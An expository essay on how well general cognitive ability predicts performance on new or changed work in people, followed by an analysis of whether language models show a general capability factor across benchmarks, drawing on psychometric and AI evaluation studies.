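Stasielowicz pooled this research in a 2020 meta-analysis, *How important is cognitive ability when adapting to changes?* The public dataset, documented in psymetadata's *Studies on the importance of cognitive ability in performance adaptation*, contains 133 correlations from 47 independent samples, or nearly three per sample. Correlations from the same people aren't independent evidence. If the errors in three such correlations correlate .50 with one another, averaging them reduces the error variance by only a third, compared with two thirds for three independent results.

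Stasielowicz (2024) describes the average correlation between cognitive ability and adaptation as non-negligible, and says its strength depends on how researchers measure adaptation. Some use objective scores on a task that changes, while others use ratings of adaptability from the people themselves or their colleagues. Research on job performance suggests that ability should predict objective scores better than ratings, since it predicts work samples much better than it predicts supervisors' opinions.

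His own 2024 study of 258 people was about a different trait, the tendency to see many opportunities in one's working future. After adjusting for education, he found that people who saw more opportunities rated themselves as more adaptable, but he found no substantial evidence that they did better when a stock-pricing task changed. An employer who asks applicants how well they handle change may learn mainly how adaptable they think they are.

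The collection varies in other ways that could affect the average. The ability measures include general tests, tests of specific abilities, and college admission scores or grades. Grades also reflect effort, so they measure GMA less directly. The tasks include simulations, video games, and situational judgment tests, in which people read about a problem at work and choose a response. Choosing a response to a written problem is different from discovering partway through a task that the right responses have changed.

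The public data include 23 variables, among them the kind of sample, the measure of ability and two ratings of the task's complexity, but none separates an immediate loss from later recovery, as Lang and Bliese did. The average correlation can therefore be positive even if abler people lose more at the change. Ana would add to a positive correlation in any study that recorded only her scores under the new rules. Stasielowicz similarly writes that average performance after a change doesn't capture the process of adapting, and he recommends the two measures from the growth model.

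### Students, simulations and short changes

Much of this evidence comes from small samples. With 73 people, an observed correlation of .30 has a 95% confidence interval of about .08 to .50. Changes in a correlation are even harder to detect. Suppose ability correlates .30 with performance before a rule change and .45 after it, and the two performance measures correlate .60 with each other. In a sample of 73, that difference would not be statistically significant (p = .12). A study this small can reliably detect only a large increase in the effect of ability, and it will often overstate any increase it detects. For the same reason, null results, such as the lack of a detectable relation between GMA and recovery, don't show that there is no relation.

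Using students probably makes ability look less important than it is in the general population, because universities select partly on ability. If the spread of students' GMA scores is 80% of the population's, correcting for range restriction would raise a correlation of .30 to about .37. Range restriction should also weaken a negative relation between GMA and transition adaptation, so the difference between abler people's losses and other people's could be even larger in the general population.

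Simulations have the advantage that a computer scores everyone by the same standard and the researcher knows exactly what changed and when. At work, a change may be gradual, and people may disagree about whether anything has changed. Feedback is also slower. The calculation that a good performer needs about 13 decisions to notice a change is based on each result arriving before the next decision. If the signs a loan officer uses to identify good borrowers stop working, the officer may not find out for a year or more.

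A change of rules is also only one kind of change. Stasielowicz describes a well-known list by Pulakos and colleagues of eight kinds of adaptation at work. They include solving problems creatively, handling emergencies, coping with stress, adjusting to other people and cultures, and learning new tasks and procedures. The radar example mostly involves learning something new and working under uncertainty. GMA might matter much less to a manager who has to win over a team in another country.

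Time scale is the hardest limitation to overcome. Laboratory tasks last at most a few hours, so "recovery" means improvement over minutes. A machinist whose firm replaces the lathes has weeks to read the manual, ask questions and practise at night. Over those weeks, ability could help the machinist accumulate knowledge. Lang and Bliese's result for reacquisition is therefore little evidence of who will be best at the new machine a year later. But nobody in these experiments had spent twenty years learning the old rules, and a veteran may have habits that a few hours of practice could not produce.

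## What must be true for a general score to carry over to untried work?

Suppose a firm gives a test of vocabulary and reasoning to a twenty-year-old who has never had a job, then hires her to plan delivery routes. Nothing in the test resembles route planning. Six things have to be true for her score to usefully predict how well she will do the job.

The ability the test measures must also help her learn the job (condition 1). People who do well on the tested tasks must also tend to do well on other tasks (condition 2). Her score must mean the same as an equal score from another applicant (condition 3), which it won't if one applicant has spent months practising the questions or has already planned routes elsewhere (condition 4). Her standing relative to other people must stay roughly the same until she does the work (condition 5). The evidence linking scores to performance comes from other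 jobs, so this job must be reasonably similar to them (condition 6).

The research on job knowledge supports condition 1 fairly well, because more able people learned more in every group studied. The other conditions need closer examination, starting with what the g factor can show about one person.

### What the g factor establishes

Because scores on mental tests correlate positively, a person's total score gives some information about how they would do on tests they haven't taken. But positive correlations don't show that there is a single cause behind them, that someone who is good at one task is good at all of them, or that every task depends on the general factor to the same degree.

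Tasks can differ greatly in how much they depend on the general factor. Spearman put the ratio of common to specific influence at 99 to 1 for Classics and 19 to 81 for judging weights. These ratios imply correlations with the factor of √.99 = .99 and √.19 = .44, so a perfect measure of it would account for nearly all the differences between children in Classics but only 19% of those in judging weights. The correlation is unknown for a task that nobody has tried.

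### How uneven is one person?

The average correlation between tests also determines how much a typical person's scores vary from one test to another. Put every test on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across people. If two tests correlate r, the squared difference between one person's scores on them is expected to be

1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r)

The variance of a set of scores is half the average squared difference between pairs of them. So if the tests in a battery have an average correlation of r, the expected variance of one person's scores across those tests is 1 − r.

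A person's scores on different tests would all be the same if r were 1, and would vary as much as different people's scores on the same test if r were 0. At r = .30, the variance of one person's scores is .70 and the standard deviation is .84, or about 12.5 points on the IQ scale, where the standard deviation across people is 15. A person who averages 110 will commonly score about 97 on some tests and 123 on others. Spearman's preparatory-school boys had more even scores, with a variance of .39, because their fifteen correlations average .61.

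Some of this unevenness is measurement error. If each test has a reliability of .80, error accounts for .20 of the .70, but the remaining .50 reflects real strengths and weaknesses.

An uneven profile limits what a total score can predict. Suppose ten tests all correlate .30 with one another and with an eleventh. Their total will correlate .49 with the eleventh test, so a person whose total is one standard deviation above average has a 29% chance of scoring below average on the eleventh. Condition 2 therefore tends to hold for people, but with many exceptions.

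### Where the general factor might come from

Spearman's explanation was that one general ability contributes to performance on every test. If so, people high in that ability should have an advantage on a mentally demanding new task from the first day, even if the task looks nothing like the test. The advantage should be larger the more the task depends on general ability. Modern versions of the theory add broad abilities, such as spatial or verbal ability, between general ability and the individual tests, so two people with the same GMA can still have different prospects in a job that calls for one of these broad abilities.

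*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) showed that the same correlations can arise without a common cause. In its mutualism model, mental skills help one another grow during development. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading teaches the child new words.

With only two skills, the model settles at

reading = own limit for reading + m × vocabulary

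vocabulary = own limit for vocabulary + m × reading

where the "own limit" is the level that a skill would reach without help from the other, and m is the strength of the help. Take m = .15. A child whose limits are both 10 ends up at 11.8 in each skill. Another child has a limit of 14 for reading and 10 for vocabulary, and ends up at 15.9 and 12.4. The second child knows more words only because reading has helped. If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally across children, the final levels will still correlate 2m ÷ (1 + m²) = .29.

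The model describes development over years, so applying it to a new job takes some inference. A skill that a worker has just begun to learn has had no time to benefit from her other skills. If a job needs mostly new skills, GMA should predict performance weakly at first and better as she learns. If it needs skills she already has, such as reading, GMA should predict performance from the start. The military data fit the first pattern poorly, because the correlation was highest in the first year, but those recruits had already finished their training when researchers tested them.

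A more direct test of mutualism is whether the general factor grows stronger during childhood, as skills have more time to help one another. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) reports such a test on 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The factor grew slightly stronger up to about age 10, but much or all of the increase may have come from age groups taking different numbers of subtests. The paper concludes that the data did not confirm mutualism, but notes important limitations.

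In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) attribute the correlations between test scores to the processes people use while taking the tests. Some processes, such as controlling attention, help on nearly any test, while others help only with one kind of content, such as words or shapes. Burgoyne (2022) explains that all tests correlate because they draw on the same general processes, and that similar tests correlate more strongly because they also share specific ones.

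A much simplified example shows how overlap produces correlations. Suppose every test uses ten processes, each equally important and unrelated to the others across people. Two tests that share three processes will correlate .30, and two that share six will correlate .60. All the correlations can be positive even if no single process contributes to every test.

Process overlap theory implies that a forecaster should ask which processes an untried job needs. GMA should predict performance well if the job demands a lot of attention, as unfamiliar work often does before habits form. It should predict poorly if the job depends mainly on processes that the GMA test doesn't use, and in that case adding a test with content similar to the job's should improve the forecast.

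Kovacs and Conway (2019) use the theory to argue that IQ is an index of specific abilities rather than a measure of an underlying general one. A consumer price index similarly summarises the prices of bread, rent and fuel without causing any of them, and it is a good guide to a household's spending only if the household buys roughly the goods the index covers. On their view, a general score is a good guide to performance in a new job only if the job uses roughly the abilities that the test samples.

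All three explanations are consistent with positive correlations among tests and with GMA predicting performance in ordinary jobs, so an employer filling such a job doesn't need to know which is right. It matters more when the work is unlike anything in the existing studies. The common-cause explanation gives the most reason to expect GMA to predict performance there too. Under the other two, whether it does depends on which skills or processes the work shares with the tests.

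### Differences between people and structure within a person

People often explain an achievement by a person's intelligence, as when they say Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) discuss this example in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. They argue that differences in a general factor may cause differences between people's scores, but that the usual evidence doesn't support the claim that a person's position on the factor causes that person's own answers.

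Their reason is that a cause has to vary together with its effect. The factor model compares many people at one time, so each person's intelligence is a fixed value within it. The data therefore support a comparison between Einstein and a less intelligent person, but not the claim that Einstein himself would have scored lower had he been less intelligent. Differences in height work the same way within a person as between people, which nobody has shown for intelligence. Platform shoes, for example, would let Einstein reach a higher shelf just as a taller man could.

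Borsboom and colleagues also imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries several rules, sees that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This description includes perception, memory and insight, but general intelligence is not a separate step. General intelligence describes how people differ in the results of such steps, and two people may get the same result in different ways.

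In *A manifesto on Psychology as idiographic science* (2004), Peter Molenaar used the concept of ergodicity, from thermodynamics, to make a more general argument about inferring one person's psychology from differences between people. A process is ergodic if following one person over time gives the same statistical pattern as comparing many people at one moment. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, explain that the process must be stationary, meaning its averages and correlations don't change over time, and homogeneous, meaning they are the same for every person. Learning violates stationarity because people improve, and ordinary differences in people's average levels violate homogeneity.

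A correlation across people can run in the opposite direction from the pattern within each person. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, give the example of typing. Fast typists usually make fewer errors than slow ones because good typists are both faster and more accurate, yet any one typist who hurries makes more errors. Someone who knew only the correlation across typists would wrongly advise them to type faster to reduce mistakes.

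### The COGITO study

Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, tested whether mental abilities show a similar gap. In their COGITO study, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 came to a laboratory for about 100 sessions each, spread over six months on average. The researchers analysed nine tasks, three for each of three abilities:

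- perceptual speed, such as deciding whether two strings of letters were identical
- episodic memory, such as recalling a list of words in order
- working memory, such as remembering four digits while adding to them and subtracting from them

The researchers used tests taken before the daily sessions began to calculate how scores correlated across people. Then, for each person, they calculated how performance on the nine tasks rose and fell together from day to day. Practice improves performance on most tasks, which can create positive correlations even if the daily ups and downs are unrelated, so they repeated the analysis after removing long-term trends.

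The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much information is lost when one pattern is used to describe another. By this measure, an individual's pattern differed from the between-person pattern by 5.90 on average. Chance alone would have produced a difference of about 0.85 if everyone's daily scores had followed the between-person pattern. For scale, the between-person pattern differed by 0.80 from a pattern with three unrelated abilities and by 11.36 from one with a single general factor. The individuals' patterns also differed widely from one another.

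The next table gives the correlation of each ability with the general factor in the average patterns.

| | Perceptual speed | Episodic memory | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between people | .27 | .54 | 1.00 |
| Within a person, day to day | .55 | .71 | 1.00 |
| Within a person, trends removed | −.06 | .82 | 1.00 |

With the trends removed, people did not generally have good working memory and good perceptual speed on the same days. Schmiedek and colleagues also calculated how evenly the nine tasks contributed to the main dimension they shared, using an index where 3 is the most even. The index was 2.93 between people, 2.08 within a person, and 1.06 within a person after removing trends. They concluded that the g factor is much less prominent within people than between them.

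They then tried to predict each person's score on one task from the same day's scores on the other eight. For almost all tasks, predictions based on the between-person correlations were no better than guessing the person's usual score. Predictions based on the person's own pattern did better.

This result is compatible with condition 2, which is about a person's usual level on different tasks, not daily fluctuations. An employer compares applicants' usual levels, and Schmiedek and colleagues say their findings don't count against using between-person patterns for selection. A stable trait hardly changes from day to day, so it can't explain daily fluctuations. The study does undermine the inference that someone who gets better at one task will therefore get better at the others.

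The results may also depend on the participants and tasks chosen. Two thirds of the participants were university students, and the nine tasks were narrow enough to repeat a hundred times. People may also have changed strategies, or put more effort into favourite tasks on bad days. Such changes would make daily scores less consistent across tasks but reveal little about how mental ability is organised.

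### Whether equal scores mean the same thing

Two applicants with equal scores should have equal ability, apart from random error. More formally, a test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same expected score whichever group they belong to:

expected score, given ability and group = expected score, given ability

Suppose an employer gives two applicants arithmetic problems written in English. They reason equally well with numbers, but one learned English last year and scores lower because she misreads two questions. For her, the test partly measures English. The employer will underestimate how well she'd do in a job that needs little reading, though the score may be a fair forecast for a job that needs a lot.

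Researchers can test for invariance by checking whether each part of a battery relates to the general factor in the same way in different groups. Invariance is a reasonable assumption for applicants who share a language and similar schooling, but a battery that passes the check in one pair of groups may fail it in another. Passing also doesn't rule out differences between individuals. Borsboom and colleagues imagine two equally intelligent people who miss the same question, one because he struggles to remember patterns and the other because he struggles to imagine rotated shapes. Their equal scores would mislead an employer whose work involves rotating shapes.

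Invariance commonly fails because people have had unequal practice. Before the hundred daily sessions in the COGITO study, the working-memory factor correlated between .82 and .96 with reasoning on an established paper-and-pencil intelligence test, depending on how long each item stayed on the screen. Afterward, the correlations were between .50 and .68, and the drop was statistically significant in two of the three timing conditions. The correlation between the perceptual-speed tasks and perceptual speed on the paper test fell from .58 to .28. After practice, scores on the same tests no longer gave the same information about people's abilities.

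Few applicants practise anywhere near that much. But even modest practice can mislead an employer if only some applicants have had it. Suppose two applicants are equally able and one gains half a standard deviation by practising similar questions. The employer will prefer the practised applicant, who has no advantage in learning the job. If everyone has had about the same practice, it raises all the scores without changing who ranks highest.

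Job experience causes the opposite problem. An applicant who has planned routes for years may outperform a more able beginner, at least at first, and the general score won't reflect this advantage. Condition 4 therefore requires applicants to have similar experience of the test and none of the work. Beginners usually come close to meeting it.

### How stable GMA is

A forecast also fails if people's ranking by ability changes after the test. In *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, Breit, Scherrer and colleagues (2024) pooled 205 longitudinal studies with 87,408 people. Rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions, averaged .76 for people tested at age 20 and retested five years later.

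With a correlation of .76 between scores at 20 and 25, someone who scores one standard deviation above average at 20 has about an 88% chance of still scoring above average at 25. Part of the gap between .76 and 1 comes from measurement error rather than real change. Stability was low in preschool children, rose quickly during childhood, and stayed high from late adolescence to late adulthood. It fell as the interval between tests grew, but the decline levelled off after about five years. General intelligence was the most stable ability, although many narrower ones were nearly as stable.

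The longest studies also found considerable stability. Breit and colleagues cite the Scottish Mental Surveys, which tested children at age 11. The children's scores correlated .67 with scores at age 70 and .54 with scores at age 90.

People's abilities can change even if their rank stays the same. Reasoning and processing speed start to decline after young adulthood, while knowledge keeps growing until late in life. If everyone slowed by the same amount, their earlier and later speed scores would still correlate perfectly.

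The effect on forecasts is modest. If performance depended only on a worker's current GMA, with a validity of .31, a score from five years earlier would have a validity of about .31 × .76 = .24. The true loss should be smaller, because the .31 already includes the effect of error in the test, and because early ability can keep helping through the knowledge a worker has since built up. Most hiring decisions concern only the next few years, so condition 5 is among the best supported for adults.

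### How far the new work may differ

Validity generalization supports forecasts for unstudied jobs that resemble studied ones. But nobody has measured validity in work that people don't yet do, and even a large collection of studies of existing jobs can't replace that measurement.

The experiments with changed rules give some evidence that a general score carries over, because abler people tended to do better under rules nobody had taught them. But those tasks lasted only hours, and researchers decided in advance what counted as a good answer. A job that is new to everyone may also lack the courses, experienced colleagues and quick feedback from which abler people learn more than others do.

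The case for condition 6 is therefore strong when a job is new only to the worker and weak when the work is new to everyone. In the second case, a forecaster has to reason from similarities to existing jobs, asking which parts of the work are already done elsewhere, how much there is to learn, and how quickly people will discover their mistakes.

| Condition | Support in people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
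| 1. The ability tested also drives learning after the test | Strong evidence that abler people learn more | Nobody can assign GMA at random to test cause and effect |
| 2. Strength in some tasks goes with strength in others within one individual | Moderate: usual levels tend to go together | At an average correlation of .30, the variance within a person is .70 |
| 3. The score means the same for everyone compared | Reasonable where language and schooling are similar | Equal scores can hide different strengths |
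| 4. People have had similar exposure to the test and none to the job | Roughly true of most beginners | Coaching or earlier experience gives some applicants an advantage |
| 5. The ability is stable over the forecast | Strong for adults: .76 over five years at age 20 | Stability is low in young children |
| 6. The new work resembles the range of jobs already studied | Strong for established jobs | Little evidence about work that is new to everyone |

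## Do language models have a general ability in the sense that people do?

Language models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others, and more consistently than people do on mental tests. In one large sample of models, the tests correlated .73 on average, compared with about .45 to .50 in people. But much of this agreement comes from comparing models that differ enormously in size and age, and it is probably much weaker among the best models of any one time. Tests written for people also group together differently in models, so the same exam result can mean something different for a model than for a person.

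### Factor analysis with models in place of people

The analysis starts from a table of results with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. After rescaling every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the simplest version divides each score as Spearman did:

score = (loading × general factor) + specific part

Each model has one score on the general factor, and each benchmark has one loading, which is its correlation with the factor. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variance in models' scores on that benchmark that the factor explains. With loadings of .9 and .7, the factor explains 81% of the variance in one benchmark and 49% in the other, or 65% on average.

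*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme hypotheses that researchers can test in this way. One is that each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, an assumption implicit in many leaderboards. The other is that a single factor accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common.

Many studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this method does not account for errors specific to one benchmark. Its percentages therefore run a little higher. If every pair of k benchmarks has correlation r, the first component captures r + (1 − r)/k of the variance. With five unrelated benchmarks, it would still capture 20% of the variance, and more in a small sample, where chance creates correlations.

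### Three factors or one?

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of benchmarks. Scores on different tasks correlated .56 on average. A criterion that balances fit against simplicity favoured three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The three-factor model fitted poorly, which is unsurprising given that it estimated 81 loadings from 29 language models.

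One of their results is hard to explain with a single ability. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of .44) but worse at language modelling (−.50).

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 were left. The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, ranging from .35 to .99 with an average of .73.

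Ilić and Gignac expected four abilities beneath a general ability, following a leading theory of human abilities, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a single factor also fitted badly. The model that fitted well had a general factor, a smaller factor for the reading and knowledge tests, and extra links between three pairs of tests. The general factor had an average loading of .81 and explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in studies of people.

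Part of the difference between models and people comes from measurement. Many of the tests had hundreds of questions and models don't get tired, so the median reliability was .97. Ilić and Gignac think human subtests reach only about .75 to .80 in practice. Correcting a human correlation of .48 for a reliability of .80 raises it to .60, which closes nearly half the gap. The tests were also less varied than a full intelligence battery, since none was spatial. But even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales, a standard human battery, correlate only .55 to .60 with each other.

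The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlated with one another at .22 to .51, so a weaker general factor could underlie them. Their study also measured next-word prediction directly, which Ilić and Gignac's did not. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, which need to cover nearly all the relevant abilities. It adds that models may need different tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults.

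Later studies have mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one across ten widely used benchmarks, each with a loading above .76. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports one for tests of creativity that remained when the researchers repeatedly drew random subsets of the models. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one component explained 75% of the variance across eight tests in Danish. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor, with some additional overlap between two knowledge-heavy exams. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest figure, from a small sample of well-known models.

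| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 62% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 domains | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The methods differ, so small gaps between these percentages mean little. Kearns's figure is the largest eigenvalue divided by the number of tests, or 11.70 ÷ 19. An eigenvalue is the amount of variance a component explains, with each test contributing one unit to the total.

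### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, combines benchmark results into one number called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across 17 benchmarks in its data, the median rank correlation between pairs was .73. Benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, correlated only slightly more strongly than benchmarks of different kinds (.79 versus .68, though Epoch reverses the two figures elsewhere in the same analysis). Epoch uses these correlations to justify a single scale.

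A plain average wouldn't work, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks once models have nearly perfect scores, and early models never took the new ones. The method behind the index, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, then connects them:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

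The computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to make the expected scores as close as possible to the actual ones. An old model that took only easy tests and a new model that took only hard ones can be placed on one scale if other models took some of each.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of .1, models at 130, 140 and 150 should score 27%, 50% and 73%. With a slope of .3, they should score 5%, 50% and 95%. On the steeper benchmark, a small gain in capability near 140 raises the score more, but the benchmark distinguishes between models over a narrower range of capability.

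A ten-point difference on the index may not represent the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that judging whether progress is speeding up requires a scale that is linear in capability, which neither human nor AI testing has. Judging which of two models is more capable doesn't require a linear scale, and choosing a model for a job usually involves this kind of comparison.

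Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. That share is well below most of the figures in the table. With about thirty benchmarks, it implies an average correlation between benchmarks of about .48, which is close to the human figure.

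A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models scored higher on it if they did relatively well at multi-step computer-use or office tasks and relatively poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch nicknamed the component "Claudiness" and relates it to Anthropic's focus on coding. A reader's notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* similarly report that the index's errors in predicting individual benchmarks form patterns and so are not purely random.

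These results depend partly on how Epoch handled missing scores, which it filled in using the five models with the most similar results. This method assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on others, so it could strengthen the common component.

### Size and release date

Language models often differ tenfold in size, and larger models tend to do better at most things. Scores on two benchmarks could therefore correlate simply because both depend on size. If each set of scores correlates .60 with size and they have nothing else in common, the tracing rule gives a correlation of .60 × .60 = .36 between them.

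In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated .54 with model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model). Assuming a straight-line relation, size accounts for 29% (.54²) of the differences in the factor. Scores on the factor rose fastest up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

Kearns tested the influence of size more directly, using 4,395 models and 19 sets of puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between the sets fell from .64 to .48 after Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size would predict. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 (62% of the variance) to 9.34 (49%).

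Kearns goes further than the thesis's results support in concluding that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. A correlation of .48 is still substantial, and size explained only 47% of the differences between models on the dominant factor.

Kearns also compared four versions of the factor model. In the standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained together. Adding size and replacing the straight-line relation between ability and score with a logistic curve produced three factors instead, with 41%, 36% and 14%. The logistic curve alone gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale was enough to remove the dominant factor. The number of factors a researcher finds can therefore depend on whether going from 50% to 60% correct counts as the same improvement as going from 89% to 99%.

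Release date has a similar effect, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had scores on all five main benchmarks. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing a straight-line trend over time lowered the share of variance explained by the first component from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks remained positive, with an average of .71.

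Neither adjustment removes everything that makes some models generally better than others. Two models of the same size can differ in the amount and quality of their training data, and two models released in the same month can come from very different developers, one from a rich company and the other from a small university group. Such differences probably explain some of the remaining correlation.

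If making a model larger improves nearly all its skills, then larger models are more generally capable, and a score that reflects size is useful for forecasting. Controlling for size answers the narrower question of whether a model that beats others of its own size at one task will also beat them at another. According to Kearns's figures, it usually will, but less reliably than when models of different sizes are compared.

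### Shared ancestry

The usual statistical methods assume that the members of a sample are independent. But many public models are modified copies of a few originals. A developer may take a model released by Meta or Mistral, train it a little further and publish it under a new name. Even separately built models learn from overlapping collections of internet text.

Ilić and Gignac recognised the problem and analysed samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, with similar results each time. For the smallest sample, they discarded models with similar names and the same number of parameters. This removes most near-copies but keeps related models with dissimilar names.

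Relatedness can make a sample much less informative than it looks. If models come in equal families, the effective number of independent models is

n ÷ (1 + (family size − 1) × similarity within families)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the 591 models belong to families of 15, with a similarity of .80 within each family. The effective number of models is 591 ÷ 12.2, or about 48. For a correlation of .73, the 95% confidence interval widens from .69–.77 to about .56–.84. The correlation would still be clearly positive, but claims about its exact size or about small secondary factors would be much weaker.

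A larger sample of the same model families wouldn't help much, and there may be no wider population to sample from. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. The population also keeps changing as developers respond to the benchmarks. Krakauer describes the models as an engineered sequence, with each intended to improve on the last. Human test-takers are more independent of one another and aren't designed to pass a particular set of tests.

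### Agreement among similar models

Someone choosing a model today will usually compare a few of the best recent ones. Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks with a long history are higher because they include models released years apart, which differ on almost any task. One such benchmark is METR's time-horizon measure, which estimates the longest task a model can complete, measured by how long it takes a human. Epoch's results for it run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking of them may well differ from those of other benchmarks.

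The range-restriction formula shows how large the effect could be. As an illustration, suppose frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, spread only 30% as widely as the full sample. A correlation of .73 then becomes

(.30 × .73) ÷ √(1 + .73² × (.30² − 1)) = .31

By the 1 − r measure, unevenness within a model is .27 in the full sample and would be .69 among frontier models. People's test results imply an unevenness of .50 to .55, so models look far more even than people in the full sample but would look less even among frontier models. The 30% figure is an assumption.

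In this calculation, the overall differences between models shrink while their particular strengths and weaknesses stay the same size, so these count for more in a ranking. The formula assumes that the restriction is on one of the two benchmarks. If instead the general factor had only 30% of its usual spread, its variance would fall from .73 to .73 × .09 = .07, while the specific variance stayed at .27. The correlation would then be .07 ÷ (.07 + .27), or about .20.

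There are few real estimates of a general factor for frontier models. Krakauer grouped models by release period and analysed four benchmarks within each period. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four released from September 2024. Krakauer suggests that the general factor split as some developers began building models that reason at length before answering.

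Four models are too few to show this. Even if four benchmarks had nothing in common, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance in four models' scores by chance. The average correlation of .43 in that last group is therefore little evidence either way. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample can't confirm a second factor. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release, the first component stayed above 90% throughout.

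Epoch's analysis of newer benchmarks is better evidence, and it implies an average correlation of about .48, well below .73. That sample still mixes strong and weak models, so the correlation among frontier models alone should be lower, though how much lower is unknown. Condition 2, that models strong in some tasks tend to be strong in others, therefore has good support when the models differ widely in overall capability, but much less when someone is choosing between two leading models.

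### Do human tests measure the same thing in models?

None of these studies gave people and models the same tests and compared the loadings, so the evidence on condition 3 (measurement invariance) is indirect.

Ilić and Gignac tried to fit the human theory to language models and failed. They had classified HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, as a test of reasoning. It correlated only .58 with a reasoning test of arithmetic word problems, but .95 with Winogrande, a sentence-completion test that they had classified as reading. The lowest correlation, .35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam, one supposed to measure reasoning and the other mathematical skill.

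The classification may be wrong here. Burnell and colleagues found that HellaSwag grouped with comprehension tasks, and a psychologist might reasonably classify it that way for people too. But they also found that two tasks meant to measure deductive reasoning loaded only weakly on the reasoning factor.

Krakauer reports another unexpected grouping. After he removed the trend over time, scores on primary-school arithmetic problems correlated .90 with scores on short programming tasks, and competition mathematics correlated .86 with graduate-level science questions. The arithmetic problems and the science questions correlated only .47. These groupings are tentative because the sample was 19 models, but they suggest that a test's subject is a poor guide to which other tests it correlates with across models.

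Removing the first component makes most of the remaining correlations negative, with an average of −.24. The data therefore can't support Krakauer's further conclusion that these negative correlations are a sign of trade-offs between skills. If five benchmarks contribute equally to the first component, each model's remainders must add up to zero, so the average correlation between the remainders has to be −1/4.

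Professional exams are the clearest example of how the same score can carry different information about a model than about a person. In Ilić and Gignac's data, models' scores on a set of questions on international law, business ethics and philosophy correlated .98 with their scores on a set on clinical knowledge, genetics and related subjects, so the two sets measured practically the same thing in models. Among people, knowledge of law predicts knowledge of genetics much less well, because each takes years of separate study.

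A human exam result is informative partly because of the years of study behind it. Someone who passes a medical exam has usually spent time with patients and learned things that the exam doesn't test. A model can pass after training on text alone, so its pass is weaker evidence that it can do the untested parts of the work. The exam may still fairly measure what it covers.

Kearns describes research in which rewording a question, or just changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted models' scores considerably. Some models have also seen test questions during training. This makes equal scores hard to interpret, whether between two models or between a model and a person. A model that memorised half the answers may get the same score as one that worked them all out.

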